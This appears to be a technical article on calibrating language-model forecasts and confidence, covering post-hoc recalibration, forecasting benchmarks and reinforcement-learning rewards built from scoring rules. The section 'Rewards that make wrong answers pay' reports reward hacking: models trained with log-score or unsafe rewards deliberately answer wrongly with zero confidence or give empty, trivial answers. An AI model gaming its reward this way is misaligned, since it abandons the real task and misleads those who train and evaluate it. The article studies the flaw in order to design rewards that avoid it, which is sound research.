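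| | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.799 | 0.723 | 0.146 | 0.104 |
| Platt scaling | 0.827 | 0.723 | 0.129 | 0.034 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.837 | 0.742 | 0.125 | 0.027 |
| Average human forecast | 0.923 | 0.958 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| 0.17 for every question | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.141 | 0 |

Platt scaling made the forecasts less extreme, the opposite of what the AIA Forecaster's multiplier did. The correction was not symmetrical around 50 percent, because accuracy rose by nearly 3 points and a symmetrical correction cannot change accuracy. Some forecasts must therefore have crossed 0.5, and since 83 percent of the answers were "no", they almost certainly crossed downward.

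The stated forecasts were worse than a constant forecast of 0.17, and after Platt scaling they were only modestly better than it. If the corrected forecasts were calibrated, their variance would be 0.141 − 0.129 = 0.012, for a standard deviation of 0.11, so most of them would be fairly close to the base rate. The AUC stayed at 0.723, as expected.

The calibrator that gives the paper its title is a language model with 1 billion parameters. It uses both the question and the stated forecast to produce a distribution over possible probabilities, rather than only rescaling the forecast. This distribution is a mixture of five Beta distributions, each with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The calibrator uses the mean of the mixture as its forecast.

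Training on outcomes alone cannot determine how wide the calibrator's distribution should be. The loss on a yes-or-no outcome is the cross-entropy of the distribution's mean, so Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20), which both have a mean of 0.6, get the same score even though the second is much narrower. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on each question or, for Polymarket questions, the spread of prices over time. This raised the AUC from 0.732 to 0.742. The rest of the gain, from 0.723 to 0.732, is possible because the calibrator takes the question as input and can correct two identical forecasts differently.

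Corrections fitted to one set of questions did not always work on another. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, Platt scaling worsened the Brier score of Qwen3-32B from 0.238 to 0.251. This could be because the share of "yes" answers was different, since the correction had been fitted to favour "no". The calibrator lowered the score to 0.228.

### Why the direction of the error differs

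Even the AIA Forecaster was not cautious under all conditions. On 64 live market questions, it had a Brier score of 0.100 with access to news and 0.361 without it. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, so its forecasts without news were far too confident for how often they were right. A model with good evidence can justify probabilities further from 0.5 than one that is guessing, but its stated probabilities may not change enough to reflect the difference in evidence.

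The systems differ most clearly in their use of averaging. Alur and colleagues corrected forecasts averaged over ten runs, which cancelled much of the noise, while the other two studies corrected single forecasts. But averages can be overconfident too. On 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, Murphy improved the log score by moving the average of five runs towards 50 percent when the runs disagreed. The gain was equivalent to 0.02 to 0.05 nats per question. On ForecastBench, leaving the average unchanged worked best.

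Question difficulty probably matters too, through the hard-easy effect described earlier. Before correction, forecasts had a Brier score of 0.114 on the AIA Forecaster's questions and 0.152 on the later GPT-5.1 questions, so pushing the forecasts away from 50 percent helped on what seems to have been the easier set.

Someone building a forecaster therefore cannot assume that its probabilities need correcting in the same direction as another system's. Fitting a multiplier and a shift to its forecasts on a few hundred resolved questions would show the right direction.

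### ForecastBench and its Brier-based score

In April 2026 the superforecasters led ForecastBench with 70.9 points, and the best AI system, from Cassi AI, had 67.9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the gap had nearly closed by July. Systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. On a preliminary ranking based only on data series, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

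The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the organisers have to adjust for differences in question difficulty. They planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were about 0.15, which is too high to show that the superforecasters are better, but does not show that the systems are equal to them.

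A system can match superforecasters without beating a market. The leading systems receive the current market price as an input. In Murphy's comparison, none of the four leaderboard systems tested did significantly better on market questions than repeating that price, although Murphy's own system did.

The benchmark's score starts from the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score))

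Always answering 0.5 gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. The official version first adjusts each question's Brier score for difficulty. Neither version measures how extreme a confident error was. For 1,000 questions with a true probability of 0.99, roughly the base rate for questions about swimming records, forecasting 0.99 gives an index of 90.05 and a cross-entropy of 0.056 nats. Multiplying the log-odds of these forecasts by √3 changes them to 0.9997, which lowers the index by only 0.05 points but raises the cross-entropy by 43 percent, to 0.080 nats.

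The leading systems have so far ranked similarly on both kinds of score. Murphy also computed a log score, and the top three stayed in the same order, with Murphy's system first, Cassi's second and GPT-5 third. Foresight-32B, a model trained for forecasting, did better than a baseline without a language model on the Brier Index and worse on the log score, but both gaps were tiny and the two had not forecast exactly the same questions.

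## Training a model on a scoring rule

Most of the corrections described so far adjust a probability after the model has produced it. A developer can instead train the model with reinforcement learning, using the quality of its probabilities as the reward. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

### Rewards of 1 and 0

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 20 percent chance of getting a question right, guessing earns an average reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way, so a model that guesses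 also looks better in published comparisons.

They propose telling the model a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with nothing gained or lost for "I don't know". An answer that is right with probability p then earns

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p is above t. The deduction is 9 points for a target of 0.9 and 3 points for 0.75 (the paper prints 2). This gives the model a reason to abstain at the right point, but not to state a probability.

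When a model states its confidence, a reward of 1 or 0 for the answer does not depend on the stated number, so the reward does not directly correct it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) and experiments by Wang and colleagues, whose Qwen3-8B barely lowered its confidence on harder mathematics, together include five comparisons of a model before and after such training. On subjects outside the training data, ECE rose by 0 to 0.06 from starting values of 0.28 to 0.48. Within the training subject, it fell in four of the five cases because the models got more answers right. In these tests, the reward added little overconfidence, but the models remained very overconfident after training.

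### Adding a Brier term

Damani and colleagues keep the point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence q. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears only if q equals p, so the model scores best by stating the true probability as its confidence. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right, and accuracy need not suffer. A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.04 on average if the model states 20 percent, and −0.60 if it states 100 percent.

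Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. The table also includes a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets.

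| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | Brier score, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

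The correctness-trained model has a Brier score equal to its error rate because its stated confidence was almost always near 100 percent. Adding the Brier term removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The stated confidence is still only moderately informative, since stating 62 percent for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.235, not much worse than the model's 0.21. On the other question sets, the model's ECE of 0.21 is less than half that of the correctness-trained model but still large.

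The results on mathematics were similar. Accuracy was 72.7 percent with the Brier term and 72.9 percent without it, while ECE was 0.10 with the term and 0.26 without it. The separate model did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.17. Prompting alone improved calibration much less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

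### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Replacing the Brier term with the log score gives an expected reward, at the best confidence, of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This expected score is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0, so it does better on average than an honest attempt with less than about a 65 percent chance of success.

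Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a small game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also answer −1, which was always wrong. The model trained with the log term soon answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time. Its Brier score, ECE and accuracy were all 0.00. The model trained with the Brier term was right 34.4 percent of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. A Brier reward without the point for correctness has the same flaw as the log version. On HotpotQA, a model that had already learned the task began giving empty or trivial answers when trained with this reward.

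Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The reward never favours a worse answer or a false confidence if

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

The first condition makes the reward proper. The second requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when the model states zero confidence in either. Damani and colleagues' reward only just meets the second condition, because both answers earn 0. Doubling the weight of the Brier term would violate it. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would then earn a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50 percent chance of being right.

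Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues. Imagine marking the same answer under every target t, and counting the model as having answered only where its confidence is above t. With a weight w(t) for each target, the total rewards are

f(c) = ∫ from 0 to c of w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫ from 0 to c of w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

The weight 2(1 − t) gives f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², which is the reward with the Brier term. Equal weights give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c). This reward penalises confident errors without limit, as the log score does, but a model never gains by giving a wrong answer on purpose. A wrong answer with 99 percent confidence loses 3.6 points under this reward and 0.98 under the Brier version.

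Every safe reward with positive weights has its highest expected value when the model states the true probability, but training seldom reaches that point, and the rewards differ in how they penalise probabilities that miss it. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less confident models. They also found that models trained with unsafe rewards gave up on selected questions in realistic datasets. Damani and colleagues had looked for this behaviour on HotpotQA with the log term and found none, though accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with the Brier term.

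### Five scoring rules on the same forecasting questions

Yes-or-no forecasting avoids the problem of deliberate errors because the question fixes the event, so the model cannot switch to an outcome that is easier to predict. A proper scoring rule is therefore a sufficient reward on its own. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five such rules as rewards in this setting.

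They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a candidate would win an election. The prompt contained summaries of articles published before the forecast date. Each version went through 200 training steps with 32 questions per step and eight forecasts per question, and only the reward differed. Besides the log and Brier scores, the rewards were:

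- the spherical score, which is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²)
- Beta(2,8), which gives most weight to decision thresholds at low probabilities
- Beta(8,8), which gives most weight to thresholds near 0.5.

The Beta scores add up the losses from decisions over all thresholds, just as the log and Brier scores were constructed earlier. Equal weights, or Beta(1,1), would give the Brier score.

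A reply without a readable probability also needs a reward. If such a reply scored better than a very bad forecast, the model could gain by writing nonsense when the evidence was confusing. Turtel and colleagues therefore set the reward for invalid output at or below the reward for the worst valid forecast: 0 for the spherical score, −1 for the Brier and Beta scores, and −8 for the log score. For the log score, they also had to limit every probability to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which makes −6.9 the worst valid reward. At most 0.27 percent of test replies were invalid in any version.

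The table gives the results on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question. The last row is calculated from the 28.5 percent of questions that resolved "yes".

| Reward | Cross-entropy (nats) | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
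| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| 0.285 for every question | 0.598 | 0.204 | 0 | 0.500 |

The log-trained model had the best cross-entropy and the lowest ECE, and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and AUC. The gap in Brier score was only 0.0005, which is weak evidence that each reward improves its own measure. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both conditions with three random seeds, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the average AUCs were identical at 0.7395. All three log-trained models still had better cross-entropy than all three Brier-trained ones, although the closest pair differed by only 0.001 nats.

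The ranking also depends on how many forecasts are used per question. With the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model has the best cross-entropy, 0.503 compared with 0.505 for the log-trained model. With a single forecast, the Beta(2,8)-trained model has the best cross-entropy, Brier score and ECE. These differences are too small to be a good basis for choosing between the leading rewards.

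Beta(8,8) is a clearer case. Its cross-entropy is hardly better than the untrained model's because of its weights. Lowering a forecast from 0.10 to 0.02 changes the reward by less than 0.0001 whether or not the event happens, so training barely guides forecasts for unlikely events. Under the Brier score, the same change raises the reward by 0.01 if the event does not happen and lowers it by 0.15 if it does.

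Turtel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that divides each improvement in the Brier score into three parts: less bias, more information about the outcome and less random noise. Less bias was the largest part for every reward. The Brier-trained model gained more information than the log-trained model but had more noise, and this difference persisted across the three seeds. The difference may come partly from reply length, as well as from the shape of the scores. In the main comparison, the Brier-trained model's replies averaged 1,089 tokens and the log-trained model's 454, so the Brier-trained model had more room to reason.

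The study did not compare the trained model with a recalibrated version of the untrained one. The untrained model's ECE of 0.110 implies that the calibration part of its Brier score is at least 0.110², or about 0.012. Log training lowered the Brier score by 0.021. A good recalibration might therefore have achieved more than half of that improvement without reinforcement learning, though it could not have achieved much of the rise in AUC.

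### Why the spread of the rewards matters

The usual training algorithm for reasoning models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares replies to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues kept the subtraction but dropped the division, because the division undoes a proper scoring rule's incentive to report accurate probabilities.

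Suppose half the forecasts in a group are 0.1 and half are 0.2, for an event with a true probability of 0.3. If the event happens, 0.2 has the better Brier reward by 0.17, and if it does not, the worse one by 0.03. On average 0.2 gains

0.3 × 0.17 − 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.03

so training should favour it. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both differences into 2, and the average becomes

0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8

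Training now favours 0.1, the worse forecast. The division has removed the information about how much each outcome should count.

Ye and colleagues prove a version for any number of outcomes. With large groups, dividing by the spread locally replaces the true probability qₖ of outcome k with a target proportional to qₖ/σₖ, where σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens. The target can be more or less extreme than the true probability, depending on these deviations. In their experiments, the forecasts became too extreme. When they trained with the division, the Brier score and the log score both got steadily worse, whichever of the two was the reward, while accuracy stayed about the same.

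### AlphaBet's training results

AlphaBet, the forecaster that Ye and colleagues trained without the division, searches for its own evidence. They started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,028 events from Polymarket. The model forecast most events on several dates before they resolved, using only news available by each date, and received a Brier reward for every forecast.

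On 230 later events, many with more than two possible outcomes, training raised GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 41.6 to 50.5 percent and lowered its Brier score, summed over outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626. Equal probabilities for all outcomes would have scored 0.771. Before training, the model picked the right outcome nearly twice as often as random guessing would, but its average log loss was about the same as that of equal probabilities. It exceeded the log loss of the crowd's forecasts by 0.726, compared with 0.727 for equal probabilities. Training reduced the model's excess to 0.399.

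To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues gave both versions of the model the same articles. With the articles the original model had found, the trained version had a Brier score of 0.642 and the original 0.702. Both scores were only about 0.015 lower with the articles the trained version had found. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities better, and a smaller part from searching better. Training on forecasts from several dates per event also helped. A version trained on one date per event scored 0.668, though it also had far fewer distinct training examples.

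### Teaching Gemma to state its own success rate

Ordinary fine-tuning can also train stated confidence, without reinforcement learning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* used it to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how often its own sampled answers were right. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, the target confidence ranged from 5 percent when none of the model's ten sampled answers was correct to 95 percent when all ten were. The training text was the model's most common answer followed by this target.

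To keep the model from learning false answers, the preregistered plan excluded every question whose most common answer was wrong. This removed 893 questions, including almost all those with low targets. The model learned to state 95 percent confidence nearly every time. The AUC of its stated confidence for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. The preregistered decision rule required stopping.

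An unplanned second attempt kept all 2,000 questions and raised the AUC to 0.774. A control with the same targets assigned to random questions stayed at 0.501, so the model had learned something about its own errors. But the model almost always stated either 5 or 95 percent. Answers marked 5 percent were right 22.3 percent of the time, and those marked 95 percent were right 77.1 percent. These shares imply a cross-entropy of about 0.72 nats, slightly worse than stating 50 percent for every answer. Replacing the two values with 22 and 77 percent would lower it to 0.53.

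One likely cause is that the test took the most probable token at each step. A model that gives "95" only slightly more probability than "5" then writes "95", just as it would if it gave "95" nearly all the probability. Accuracy also did not recover after the fix and stayed at 49.7 percent. The evidence for the fix comes from one model and one training run.

### Confidence values that a model never tries

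A filter had removed low-confidence examples from Gemma's training data. In reinforcement learning, such examples can also be scarce because the model rarely writes them. Wang and colleagues sampled replies from three reasoning models before any training on confidence. Fewer than 5 percent of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

A reward can only reinforce what the model samples. Let πᵢ be the share of replies that state confidence value i, uᵢ the expected reward for that value and J the average reward over all values. Wang and colleagues show that the slope of the average reward with respect to the logit of value i is

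πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Suppose a model answers certain questions correctly 30 percent of the time, but states a probability of 0.95 in 99 percent of its replies and 0.30 in the rest. With a Brier reward, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the logit for 0.30, the correct value, is 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the slope would be 0.106, about 25 times as large. At the original 1 percent rate, if eight replies were sampled per question, 92 percent of the groups would have no reply stating 0.30.

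Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies per question and set each reply's target confidence halfway between the share of replies to that question that were correct and the reply's own result (1 if correct, 0 if not). They then build a training set with equal numbers of replies for each target value. To avoid the problem that the Gemma filter was meant to prevent, they train the model's reasoning and answers only on correct replies, but train its confidence on all of them.

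The table below shows how training on mathematics with Damani and colleagues' reward affected Qwen3-8B. Each figure is an average over eight test sets.

| | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, reward only | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| Mathematics, fine-tuning first | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.128 | 0.086 |
| Other subjects, reward only | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.311 | 0.312 |
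| Other subjects, fine-tuning first | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.232 | 0.182 |

ECE, Brier score and AUC also improved with four other confidence rewards. But on subjects other than mathematics, training with the reward alone gave a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always stating 50 percent, and the full procedure barely beat it. The algorithm may be part of the reason, since Wang and colleagues describe a version of GRPO that divides rewards by their spread, a step that Damani and colleagues left out.

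Training can also target answer frequencies instead of stated numbers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a bonus to the correctness reward when a correct reply agrees with the other replies to the same question, or when a wrong reply disagrees with them. GRPO already samples several replies per question, so this needs no extra sampling. The method also depends on variety among the replies. If they all give the same wrong answer, they all get the same reward, and comparing them within the group cannot favour any of them.
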